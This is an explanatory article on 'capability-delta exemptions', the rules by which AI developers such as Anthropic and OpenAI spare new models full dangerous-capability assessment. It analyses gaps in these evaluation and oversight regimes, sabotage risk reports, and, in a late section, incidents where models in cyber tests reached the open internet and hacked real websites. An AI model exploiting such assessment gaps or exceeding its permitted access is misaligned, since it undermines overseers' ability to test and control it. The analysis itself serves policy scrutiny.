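# Capability-delta exemptions: when a new AI model is spared full assessment because it is little more capable than an assessed one

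## What a capability-delta exemption is and why developers want one

A capability-delta exemption is a rule that waives or lightens the assessment of a new AI model if its capability exceeds that of an already assessed model by no more than a set margin. The "delta" is the difference in capability. Several AI developers have such rules in their safety policies, and regulators have adopted similar ones. The rules apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which developers test before release for abilities such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks.

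Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, applied such a rule in 2025. In May it released Claude Opus 4 after a long round of these tests. Less than three months later it released Claude Opus 4.1, which was slightly better. The new model solved 18 of 35 hacking exercises, compared with 16 for the old one, and an average of 18.4 of 42 hard programming problems, compared with 16.6. On one virology task it scored a little lower, 0.67 against 0.72. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), published with the new model, reported that the company's policy required no new tests for catastrophic risk, because Opus 4.1 was not "notably more capable" than Opus 4. Anthropic still ran a set of automated tests, but it skipped the tests that needed human participants and did not ask its government partners for another round of testing before release.

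### What a full assessment takes

Anthropic skipped a full assessment for Opus 4.1. A full assessment is the complete set of dangerous-capability tests, threat analysis and written justification that a policy or law requires. Anthropic's policy at the time used the term "comprehensive assessment". *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three main kinds of test for misuse. In automated assessments, software poses the tasks and scores the answers. In expert red-teaming, specialists question the model at length to find out how much dangerous help it can give. Human uplift trials compare people who do a task with the model's help to people who have only ordinary internet search.

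Opus 4 went through all three. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for that model, the company tested several snapshots taken during training, including versions without safety training, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. In the uplift trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average and those with Opus 4 scored 63%, a ratio of 2.53. Biosecurity staff at the consulting firm Deloitte spent three days questioning the model. One internal team then wrote up the findings and another criticised them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decided which safeguards the model needed.

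Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic therefore released Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards as a precaution. It did rule out the next threshold, which concerns help to state weapons programmes.

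Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which governed both releases, set a target of about a month for the tests and the decision. Besides running the tests, the company had to map the likely routes to harm, forecast how far results might improve before the next round, and show that realistic attackers could not get seriously useful results out of the model. Showing this depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, agent software or fine-tuning that testers use to draw out the most a model can do.

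The most realistic trials take longer than a month. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put 153 novices in a working laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, about half of them with access to the leading AI models. Of those with access, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, which was not a significant difference. Anthropic published its results for Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025, so one of the model families under study already had a newer model when the trial ended on 22 August.

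### The five parts of an exemption

Any exemption of this kind has to settle five things. The right-hand column gives Anthropic's answers for Opus 4.1.

| Part | What it settles | Claude Opus 4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | Which earlier model serves for comparison | Claude Opus 4 |
| Measure | How the developer expresses the gap in capability | Automated tests in risk-relevant domains, converted into effective compute |
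| Margin | The largest gain that still leaves the new model exempt | Anything under fourfold |
| Time limit | How long the earlier assessment stays good | Six months' worth of fine-tuning and elicitation improvements |
| Duties waived | What the developer may leave out | The entire full assessment |

The reference model need not be the direct predecessor. Claude Opus 5 was an upgrade to Claude Opus 4.8, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 compares it with Claude Fable 5, the company's most capable general-access model at the time. It matters more whether the reference has itself had a full assessment. A fixed reference changes only when the developer fully assesses another model, while a moving reference may itself have been exempt, which lets a developer chain one exemption to the next. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy used a fixed reference, the last model to have had a comprehensive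 assessment. A developer can also use a rival's model as the reference, which is an argument about marginal risk, the risk a model adds to that already posed by other available models and tools.

Effective compute, the measure in the table, expresses a performance gain as the multiple of training compute that would have produced it. A fourfold increase means that the new model improves on the old one by as much as if the developer had trained the old one with four times the computation. The number comes from a screening test, the cheaper check that decides whether a full assessment is needed. (This is the "preliminary assessment" of Anthropic's policy.)

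The time limit is there because the measure doesn't capture every gain in capability. Much of a model's improvement comes from post-training, which is everything done to it after its initial training on text, including reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. Further gains come from better elicitation. Anthropic counted these gains in calendar time because it had no metric for them. Better elicitation can make even an unaltered model more capable than it was when assessed. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, warns that months after release users may find ways to draw out abilities that they couldn't reach at launch. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside assessment, scores developers on whether they set the frequency of evaluation by changes in effective compute or by fixed periods,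 and gives zero to a developer whose framework has neither.

Exemptions differ in which duties they waive. Opus 4.1 was exempt from the whole assessment, whereas other versions of the idea only shorten it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the exemption concerns the duty to publish an analysis of an individual model's risks between the company's regular reports. That duty applies if the company publicly deploys a model "significantly more capable" than all those it has already analysed in public.

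### "No more capable" and "slightly more capable"

The basic rule fits on one line. Write C for capability on the chosen measure and k for the margin. The new model is exempt if

C(new) / C(reference) < k

and, where the rule has a time limit, if that limit has not yet passed. Anthropic's rule for Opus 4.1 had k = 4.

With k = 1, the rule exempts a new model if it is no more capable than the reference model. Strictly, the formula doesn't exempt a model that exactly ties with the reference, but tests are too noisy for this to matter. On a set of creative biology questions, for example, Opus 4.1 scored 0.48 and Opus 4 scored 0.47, each give or take 0.09. With k above 1, the rule also exempts a model that is slightly more capable, which requires a different inference. Under k = 1, the new model stays within a range of capability that testers have already examined, whereas under k = 4 it may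 be well outside that range, and the developer is assuming that nothing dangerous lies between the two levels.

Suppose the tests raise an alarm at a capability of 100, in arbitrary units, and the capability threshold is 300. A model at 99 passes. Under k = 1, its exempt successors stay below 99, far short of the threshold. Under k = 4, the next model may reach almost 396 without a full assessment, well past the threshold. For the rule to be safe, the threshold must be at least k times the alarm level, which is 400 in this case. The gap between the alarm level and the threshold is the safety buffer, which covers growth between assessments. A rule with k = 1 needs no buffer for growth in measured capability, but it still needs one for measurement error and later gains from elicitation.

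How much a model can improve without a new assessment can depend on how close it is to a capability threshold. Anthropic allowed its Responsible Scaling Officer to hold further training to less than the default fourfold increase if an assessment put a model just below a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum accepts modest gains without in-depth assessment when a model is far from any threshold, because even a large measurement error would not bring it close. The Forum cautions in its report that small benchmark improvements nearer the threshold could correspond to real progress towards danger.

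How much the choice of reference matters also depends on k. If k = 1, no model in a chain of exemptions can be more capable than the first, at least on the chosen measure, but later models can exceed it if k is larger and the reference moves.

A single policy can use both values of k. In version 2.2, Anthropic used k = 4 to decide when to test again. It also promised to pause the training of any model with capabilities "comparable or greater" than those of a model that needed stronger security than the company had in place, and it defined that phrase as an effective-compute ratio of 1 or more. This second rule compares the new model with one already known to need more protection, so similarity is a reason to pause the new model's training.

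In 2026 Anthropic often reported comparisons of the k = 1 kind. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the capability frontier beyond Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. It also reported that Opus 5 was "not more capable overall" than Fable 5. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, its website summarising test results, has much the same wording for Claude Sonnet 5.5. In each case the company still ran evaluations and used the comparison to help interpret them.

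### Two other kinds of threshold

A capability-delta exemption differs from a capability threshold, though both involve measuring a model and comparing the result with a set level. A capability threshold marks an absolute level of danger, regardless of what other models can do, and a developer whose model crosses it must add safeguards. The exemption is relative to an earlier model and determines only whether the developer must do a full assessment. A weak model that is ten times as capable as its predecessor doesn't qualify for the exemption, even though it may be far below any threshold. A model about as capable as its predecessor does qualify, even if both have crossed a threshold. This may have been the case for Opus 4.1, because Anthropic had been unable to rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the lower weapons threshold. Anthropic released Opus 4.1 under the same stronger safeguards as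 Opus 4.

A training-compute threshold, by contrast, is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, so it needs no earlier model for comparison. The Frontier Model Forum says some developers may let models below a basic cutoff skip assessment altogether, unless they have specialised abilities, as a model trained mainly on biological sequences might. Effective compute tracks performance instead. If a developer trains a new model with as many operations as the last one but uses better methods, its raw compute is the same, but its effective compute could be two or three times as high.

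### The case for exempting

The argument for these exemptions has four premises. The first is that risk rises with capability, so a model that can do no more than its predecessor can do no more harm. The second is that the predecessor's assessment reached a sound conclusion. The third is that the developer can measure the capability gap between the two models well enough to tell a small gap from a large one. The fourth is that testing effort is scarce, since otherwise there would be no reason to skip a full assessment, however similar the models were.

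Developers feel the shortage of testing time most directly. Anthropic's original 2023 policy called for a new round of testing every three months. When the company extended the interval to six months, it explained that the shorter one had forced its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough ones and better methods. On this view, an exemption can improve safety because a team can use the weeks it would have spent retesting Opus 4.1 to develop a better test for its successor.

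Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, make a similar point about uplift trials. Frontier models advance from week to week and a large trial can take months, so requiring new trials too often could halt the whole process. They propose estimating a minor new version's uplift by regression on its benchmark scores, and running trials with people only for spot checks and for versions whose predicted uplift passes a preset level. This would also be a screening test, but predicted uplift is more directly related to harm than effective compute is.

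The Frontier Model Forum's estimates show how much testing an exemption can save. Comparing a new model with an earlier one, mostly by automated benchmarks, takes days. Testing whether a model removes specific obstacles to an attack can take up to a couple of weeks, or longer if early results show that more work is needed. Simulating an attack from end to end is so expensive that it may not be feasible for every model.

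Outside testers, too, often get little time with models and limited access to them, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Some testers told Axios that they now had days with a model before release, where they used to have weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). The same article describes American companies racing to get new models to market. That race gives developers a simpler reason to want exemptions, because a model that needs no full assessment can go on sale sooner.

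A developer that relies on an exemption shows that the new model resembles an old one and presumes from this that the new model is safe, without showing it directly. The safety case for both models therefore depends on the earlier finding, and any mistake in that finding affects both. The new model must also meet any conditions the finding depended on, such as safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum allows the inference in two situations: the new model is less capable than one that was safe without safeguards, or it is similar to one that specific safeguards made safe and will have similar safeguards itself. Opus 4.1 belonged to the second group. Anthropic referred readers to the third-party assessments of Opus 4 for outside evidence about Opus 4.1's risks.

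## Anthropic's rule: from "notably more capable" to "significantly more capable"

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. Under every version, the company compares new models with older ones. Until February 2026, the comparison determined whether Anthropic had to test a new model for dangerous capabilities. Since then, it has determined whether Anthropic must publish a separate analysis of the model's risks or can wait for its next regular report. The policy also used to set a numerical threshold for how much more capable a new model had to be, but now leaves this to judgement.

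### Version 1.0: a fourfold interval and a sixfold buffer

Under version 1.0, Anthropic committed to testing its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training runs, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic who compares AI companies' safety commitments, quotes this rule in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024). The testing schedule in effect exempted any model that fell between two rounds. For example, a model released two months after the last round, with a threefold gain in effective compute, did not need its own tests.

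Anthropic wanted the tests to give early warning of dangerous capabilities. Its staff used the term "yellow line" for the test score at which they could no longer rule out a dangerous capability, and "red line" for the capability threshold itself. The policy called for a safety buffer of 6x effective compute between the two.

The buffer had to be larger than the testing interval because a model just under the yellow line could have a successor with almost four times the effective compute before the next test. A 6x buffer covers that growth and leaves a further factor of 6/4, or 1.5, for improvements that effective compute doesn't measure, mainly those from post-training and elicitation.

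Anthropic's own estimates allow a rough check of whether 1.5 was enough. In a footnote to version 2.0, which Stein-Perlman also quotes, the company estimated that progress averaged about 35x a year between 2018 and 2024, the product of 4.2x from additional training compute, 2.8x from better algorithms and an informal 3x from post-training. At 3x a year, post-training contributes a factor of 3^(1/4), or about 1.3, in three months. A model could then improve by at most 4 × 1.3, or about 5.3, between two tests, which is within the buffer. In six months, post-training contributes 3^(1/2), or about 1.7, and the maximum rises to 6.9, which exceeds the buffer.

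The three-month limit and the sixfold buffer therefore depended on each other. After Anthropic doubled the time limit to six months in 2024, a 6x buffer would no longer have covered the worst case. Stein-Perlman suspects that 3x a year is too high for post-training, but any rate above 2.25x would still push the worst case past 6x. In the average case, 35x a year comes to about 5.9x in six months, just inside the old buffer.

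### The screening test in versions 2.0 to 2.2

In version 2.0, released in October 2024, Anthropic split its testing into a screening test and a full assessment. The next two versions kept this procedure. Version 2.1 added a weapons threshold and split the threshold for automated AI research in two. Version 2.2 narrowed the list of insiders Anthropic's security had to withstand.

In its screening test, Anthropic counted a model as "notably more capable" if it reached either the fourfold margin or the six-month limit. The Responsible Scaling Officer could also ask for a full assessment on other grounds.

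A model was due for assessment after six months even if it showed no gain on the automated tests. This included models Anthropic had already released, because the company screened existing models as well as new ones. Claude Opus 4, assessed in May 2025, would have been due again around November even if Anthropic had built nothing else. On the company's own estimates, the time limit would usually run out first. Leaving out post-training, annual growth of 4.2x times 2.8x is about 12x, which is only 3.4x in six months.

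The policy allowed the officer to order a full assessment of a model that had passed the screen, but not to waive one that a measured trigger required.

If neither trigger applied and the officer did not step in, "no further testing" was necessary, and the screening result was the only new evidence the policy required. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during a model's initial training, using a weighted mix of datasets related to its thresholds, such as coding and science. It called this an open research question and reserved the right to switch to another metric. An exempt model could therefore be released on the basis of a provisional measure, without any expert having tried to get dangerous help from it.

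In a full assessment, Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold even after improvements that a moderately resourced group could make. The company also left headroom for the chance that, in the months after testing, someone would steal the model or modify it through Anthropic's own fine-tuning service. If Anthropic couldn't show that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it, add the stronger safeguards, and assess the model against the next threshold up. An exemption therefore spared Anthropic both the work of testing and the risk of failing to meet this standard.

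For models close to a threshold, the policy relied on the officer's power to limit further training to less than the default 4x. If a threshold is only 2x away, the default step would let the next model reach almost twice the threshold level before anyone had to assess it. A smaller step prevents this, but Anthropic made it optional and gave no formula for its size.

### Why Anthropic dropped the three-month limit and the buffer

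Besides the rushed testing that it gave as its reason for the longer interval, Anthropic had a record of small breaches to explain. In October 2024, on the web page where it logs changes to the policy, Anthropic listed four ways in which it had fallen short of version 1.0 during the first year:

- It finished its most recent round of tests three days after the three-month limit.
- It replaced the sample tasks for testing autonomy with others and did not update the policy, which arguably required an update.
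- It left basic elicitation techniques out of some tests, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.
- In one domain, which it did not name, it had not designed the tests to establish the 6x buffer.

The company judged that all four posed minimal risk. This is easy to accept for the late tests, because post-training gains of 3x a year amount to less than 1% in three days, and Anthropic said its teams had used the time to improve their elicitation.

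The missing buffer is more serious, because the fourfold interval was safe only if the buffer existed. To establish a 6x buffer, a developer has to predict what a model with six times the effective compute could do. Anthropic said its techniques could not predict this confidently, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It thought this was acceptable while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but conceded that it might need numerical predictions later.

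Anthropic removed the requirement in version 2.0. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes this to the science of evaluation being too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. Instead, testers had to match the effort a real attacker would make, and the company had to forecast informally how far results might improve before the next round. Anthropic kept the 4x interval even though it had given up the figure it had used to show that 4x was safe.

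Weak elicitation also uses up the buffer, because a model that can do more than its testers found is closer to the red line than its score indicates. In its report on an earlier model, Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic had said it expected that it had "substantially under-elicited" the model's capabilities. In October 2024 it called the risk of substantial under-elicitation low. Stein-Perlman did not believe this. A member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, who had worked on the policy, replied that there had been significant under-elicitation, but that the model was far enough from the thresholds that the risk of crossing them was low. Stein-Perlman already agreed that the risk was low. But both were relying on the model's distance from the thresholds, which Anthropic had no reliable way to measure.

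The autonomy tests led to a longer argument. In version 1.0, the red line for autonomy was a 50% success rate on tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours. Anthropic then set its yellow line at 50% on five such tasks. Stein-Perlman at first accused the company of presenting the red line as a warning sign, but later withdrew the charge. Another commenter in the same discussion pointed out that if the five tasks were typical of the whole class, the yellow line was no lower than the red line, and that five tasks are too few to tell whether a model has reached it. A model that could do exactly half of all such tasks would have an even chance of passing two or fewer of the five, and so of not reaching the yellow line. Anthropic did count a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten attempts, which made the test more sensitive, but nobody calculated how much buffer this created.

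Stein-Perlman's main objection to the new schedule was that Anthropic promised to run screening tests "routinely" but did not say how often. If it ran them every two months, he argued, it might screen a model five and a half months after the last full assessment, find that six months had not yet passed, and not check again until the seven-and-a-half-month mark. He wanted Anthropic simply to promise a full assessment at least every six months.

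The Anthropic employee answered that the policy already contained this promise. Another commenter thought the change was meant to set when an assessment had to start, because version 1.0 required the company to finish within three months without knowing how long the work would take. Stein-Perlman accepted that Anthropic intended to keep to six months, but it bothered him that he could not tell other people exactly what the company had committed to.

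His reading of the text seems right. The six-month trigger took effect only when someone checked it, and Anthropic then allowed itself about a month to complete the assessment. In his example, eight and a half months could pass between finished assessments.

He thought six months was reasonable for the models of 2024. He expected that as models came closer to being dangerous and progress sped up, he would become uncomfortable with a developer that relied on tests from earlier in the year instead of testing the final model before release. But he also noted that testing every final model is costly and delays its release, which gives developers a reason to rush the tests.

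### Opus 4.1, Opus 4.6 and the sabotage reports

Claude Opus 4.1 passed the version 2 screen about halfway through the time limit. Its exemption depended on the safeguards it shared with Opus 4, including classifiers, which are filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic later disclosed that the classifiers had not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025, when it first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Opus 4.1 was released during that period. A new round of capability tests would not have revealed the gap, because it was unrelated to the models' abilities. Version 2.2 also required Anthropic to review and re-approve its safeguards at least once a year, whether or not it had a new model, and this review was better suited to finding the gap.

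By the time of Claude Opus 4.5, full assessments no longer showed clearly whether a model had reached one of the thresholds, the ability to automate the work of a junior AI researcher. Anthropic reported that ruling this ability out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked. So it also promised to write a sabotage risk report, on whether a model might secretly work against the company or its users, for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities".

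Anthropic first applied this promise to Opus 4.6. In February 2026 it determined that the model had not crossed the research threshold, but published the sabotage report anyway. The report came out shortly after the model did, as Anthropic had said it would.

The promise was an unusual capability-delta rule because its reference model would stay Opus 4.5 however many models followed. A long series of small improvements could not escape the rule, because eventually one model would clearly exceed Opus 4.5, and so would every stronger model after it. But Anthropic put no number on "clearly", and it promised to write a report without committing to a set list of tests. Version 3.0, two weeks later, kept both of these features but dropped the permanent reference model.

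### Versions 3.0 and 3.4

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. It now publishes most of its risk analysis in Risk Reports, which come out every three to six months and cover all its publicly deployed models together. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research institute GovAI, explains that the reports overlap with the system cards for individual models but also assess the level of risk. The first Risk Report, published the same month, lists every Claude model by release date in an appendix.

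Versions 3.0 and 3.4 differ in which earlier models a new public model must significantly exceed before it needs its own analysis between Risk Reports. They also differ in the test for models the company uses only internally.

| | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference for a public model | "any of the models covered in the most recent Risk Report" | "all models for which we have publicly analyzed risks" of three named kinds, in any document |
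| Measure and margin | "Significantly more capable", as Anthropic determines | The same |
| Duty for a public model | Publish a discussion of how the model changes the Risk Report's analysis | Publish an analysis of the model's relevant risks |
| Reference for an internal model | Anthropic's public models | All models with a public analysis of misalignment or automated-research risks |
| Test for an internal model | Could pose significant additional risks | Could pose risks of those two kinds that significantly exceed the reference models' |
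| Deadline for an internal model | 30 days after Anthropic determines that the test is met | The same |

The three kinds of risk in version 3.4 are chemical and biological weapons production, misalignment in high-stakes settings (an AI system sabotaging important work) and automated research and development. The new wording almost certainly dates from version 3.3, of May 2026. Anthropic says in that version's changelog that it refined these between-report analyses, and none of the five changes it lists for version 3.4 concerns them.

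The change from "any" to "all" removes an ambiguity. "More capable than any of the models" normally means more capable than all of them, but a reader could take it to mean more capable than at least one. Almost every new model would meet that second condition, since a Risk Report also covers old and weak models.

Widening the set of reference models means that version 3.4 can exempt a model that version 3.0 would not. Any model that triggers the duty under version 3.4 would also have triggered it under version 3.0, because everything in the latest Risk Report also counts as publicly analysed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, for example, after the stronger Claude Mythos Preview. Under version 3.0, Anthropic would compare Opus 4.7 with the models in the February Risk Report, which came out before Mythos Preview. If Opus 4.7 was significantly more capable than those models, it would need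 its own discussion, even though Anthropic had already published an analysis of a more capable model. Under version 3.4, the analysis of Mythos Preview is enough. Skipping the separate discussion is sensible as long as the analysis of the stronger model also applies to the weaker one.

The newer wording also makes it easier for the reference models to change. Under version 3.0, they stayed the same until the next Risk Report. If Anthropic had made three small improvements in a row between reports, it would have compared each new model with the same reported models, and the third might well have been significantly more capable than any of them. Under version 3.4, a model can serve as a reference if its system card contains some analysis of one of the three kinds of risk. Anthropic can therefore compare the second model with the first and the third with the second, and never find a significant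 difference. How much protection remains depends on how thorough the system cards are, and the policy sets no minimum standard for the analysis.

The regular Risk Reports limit how far this can go, because they must include evaluations of every publicly deployed model, however small the improvement. But a model can wait longer than the three to six months between reports, because in version 3.4 Anthropic allowed each report to describe the situation up to 30 days before publication. The report published on 14 August 2026 covers the period to 15 July. A model released on 16 July could therefore wait for the next report, which might not be due until the middle of February 2027, seven months after the release. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews AI companies' safety documents at length, writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that a month's lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems like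 quite a while.

Anthropic also expects to analyse similar models together within a Risk Report, as long as it justifies the grouping. This is close to the older exemption, since one analysis covers several similar models, but Anthropic must now defend the similarity in a public document. The policy does not specify how similar the models have to be.

### A margin without a number

Anthropic has not defined "significantly". Version 2.2 defined "notably more capable" numerically, and although the number was hard to measure, an outsider could at least ask what it was. The policy sets no benchmark, ratio or screening test for "significantly more capable" and leaves the decision to the company. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls on how to interpret it.

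External checks on that judgement are weak. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to review whether it has followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its substantive conclusions were right. A reviewer could find that Anthropic failed to publish a required analysis, but whether one was required depends on the company's own view of the model. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request an outside review of a Risk Report. Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so for the August report, and thinks it should next time.

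Anthropic's lapses in 2024 partly support a looser standard. The company missed a precise deadline by three days, with no plausible effect on safety, and could not demonstrate a precise buffer because the science did not exist. Technical compliance with such numbers takes effort that might otherwise go into better tests. Stein-Perlman accepted a version of this argument in 2024 when discussing safeguards. He came to think that committing to specific measures in advance would waste resources, because nobody yet knew which would work best. He added that strong versions of the looser approach need outside auditing.

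Mowshowitz is less forgiving because of how companies have treated their thresholds. If a model technically crosses a line but seems harmless, he expects the company to redraw the line or find some way around it. He would like companies to honour their thresholds even when they think a case should not count, because they are likely to find excuses when they are in a hurry to release a model. A company that has not defined "significantly" can decide each case as it arises without redrawing anything, and observers have no earlier commitment to hold it to.

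The decision also has smaller consequences than it used to. Under version 2.2, a model found to be notably more capable went through a process that could end with Anthropic restricting its release or pausing the training of other models. Under version 3, a finding of "significantly more capable" leads to a publication and does not in itself delay anything. Anthropic must still report regularly on its risks and explain why it thinks the benefits justify them.

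### Models that stay inside the company

Before 2026, the rule applied to every model Anthropic trained, released or not. Version 3 has a separate test for internal models, based on risk instead of capability. Under version 3.0, a Risk Report covered an internal model if it could pose significant risks beyond those of the public models. These included all the risks behind Anthropic's capability thresholds, such as weapons. From version 3.4 on, only high-stakes misalignment and automated research count. One rationale for the narrower list is that a model only employees can use offers little to an outsider who wants a weapon, unless the model is stolen.

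The rule always covers any model that Anthropic deploys internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research, whatever its test scores. Because this criterion depends on what the model is used for, a developer can apply it without measuring how capable the model is.

The 30-day deadline for internal models runs from the day Anthropic determines that a model meets the test, not from the day staff start using it. The policy sets no deadline for making that determination. To compensate in part, Anthropic must say in each Risk Report whether its decisions to deploy such models between reports still appear reasonable.

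The August 2026 report covers two unreleased models. Model 1 is broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, according to the report's descriptions as quoted by Mowshowitz. Model 2 is "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", but is not as large a jump as the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

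Model 2's lead depends on the measure. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, it leads by 1.5 points, which Mowshowitz equates with about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. This gap is much larger, and the test is directly relevant to automated research, one of the two risks that count for an internal model. Mowshowitz thinks the index probably understates Model 2's capabilities, because Anthropic may have built the model for internal work and not given it a full range of general skills.

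The same test also shows that a single measure can be unreliable for ranking models. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it called the model the most capable it had ever trained, but Mythos 5 scored lower than the older Mythos Preview as a substitute for researchers.

Because Anthropic has published a risk analysis of Model 2, an internal model, version 3.4 allows Model 2 to serve as a reference for public models. If Anthropic released a new model about as capable as Model 2, it could conclude that the new model was not significantly more capable than all the models it had analysed. But no member of the public has ever tried to misuse Model 2. The policy also joins the three kinds of risk with "or". Read literally, it could let Anthropic rely on an analysis of one internal model's misalignment risks to put off analysing a public model's usefulness for weapons until the next Risk Report. Nothing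 suggests that Anthropic has used the wording in this way, and it would probably say that it didn't intend this.

### The rule in use since Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, of April 2026, was the kind of model the new duty was meant for. In its system card, Anthropic described a "striking leap" in scores on many benchmarks and included a section on how the model changed the analysis in the latest Risk Report. Anthropic also judged the model significantly more capable than any before it and published a separate risk report that examined how an AI model with powerful access inside an organisation might abuse that access. The lack of a numerical threshold made no difference here, because the jump would have exceeded any reasonable one. The description of Model 2 suggests that the company has since used this jump as an informal yardstick for what counts as a large increase in capability.

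For smaller steps in capability, the regular reports have mattered more than the comparison between models. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity tests. According to Mowshowitz, models had unintended access to the open internet in 141,006 test runs and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed its records after similar trouble at OpenAI. A rule that requires a new analysis only when a model is more capable would not have prompted this revision, because the models involved had not become more capable.

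The comparison in version 3.4 of the policy covers three kinds of risk, and cyberattacks are not among them. Mowshowitz finds the same omission odd in the August report. In the card for the 5.1 models, Anthropic reports that they have the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it has released, and that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on almost all the card's cyber evaluations. If a model improved greatly at hacking but only slightly at everything else, Anthropic would decide whether that made it significantly more capable.

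## How OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others decide that a new model needs less testing

OpenAI exempts models by leaving them outside the scope of its policy, not by setting a numerical margin like Anthropic's old 4x. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers a new or updated deployment only if the system could plausibly reach a capability threshold and no existing Safeguards Report deals with the risks at that threshold. A Safeguards Report describes how a model could cause severe harm, which protections OpenAI has put in place and how well they work. OpenAI can release anything else without assessing it under the framework.

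### Which systems OpenAI's framework covers

OpenAI sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it significantly worsens an existing kind of threat, and the Critical level if it creates a new kind. OpenAI must have safeguards ready before it releases a model at either level, and also during development if the model is Critical.

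The condition about existing reports means that even a dangerous model can be exempt. Suppose OpenAI has written a Safeguards Report for a model at the High level in biology. If the successor is also High and has the same safeguards, it poses no unaddressed risk unless it might reach Critical. On this wording alone, the successor could be much more capable and still be exempt, because High means helping a novice make a known weapon, while Critical means helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new one.

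OpenAI narrows the exemption by listing examples of what the framework does cover:

- every frontier model that it plans to release, such as its reasoning models o1 and o3
- any agentic system (one that acts on its own over many steps) that substantially advances the frontier, including important ones used only inside the company
- an existing model whose conditions of use change so much that the old reports no longer reasonably apply, for instance because OpenAI releases its weights or lets customers fine-tune it
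- incremental updates and distilled models "with unexpectedly significant increases in capability"

A distilled model is a smaller one trained to imitate a larger one. The last example is OpenAI's version of a capability-delta rule. It implies that the new model is compared with the one OpenAI updated or distilled. The framework contains no measure or number for a "significant" increase, and the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, decides ambiguous cases.

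OpenAI has to test an update to discover that it is "unexpectedly" capable, but the framework does not require tests of updates outside its scope. Developers benchmark every model they sell, so OpenAI would probably notice a large jump in coding or mathematics. It could more easily miss one in virology, which few customers ask about.

In a footnote, OpenAI adds a more specific exemption for models that it distils, fine-tunes or quantizes (stores at lower numerical precision to make them cheaper to run). If the original model was below High, the derived one will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that its capability has increased significantly. The footnote does not cover models derived from a High original. It also doesn't mention tests, so it is unclear whether anyone has to check the derived model first.

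The example about conditions of use covers a change that a purely capability-based rule would miss. Releasing a model's weights does not change its test scores, but it lets outsiders remove the safeguards.

OpenAI sets no time limit. It treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, and says it watches for better techniques and reassesses "as needed". Anthropic's six-month limit was stricter.

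### Automated tests first, expert tests on request

A model covered by the framework does not automatically get a full assessment like the one Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4. OpenAI first runs automated tests, called Scalable Evaluations, with thresholds set in advance. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and, if the model stayed below the thresholds, may conclude that it has not reached High capability and recommend no further action. The group can also ask for a "deep dive", which may include expert red-teaming, laboratory studies or work by outside assessors.

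OpenAI's screening test compares a new model with a fixed score, while Anthropic's compared it with an earlier model. A model that reaches OpenAI's score triggers a review even if its predecessor was only one point below. The method depends on the automated tests being good proxies for real danger, and OpenAI plans periodic deep dives partly to check this. OpenAI says it relies on automation because of the pace of its releases. Advances in reasoning let it produce better models with less additional training, so it releases them more often.

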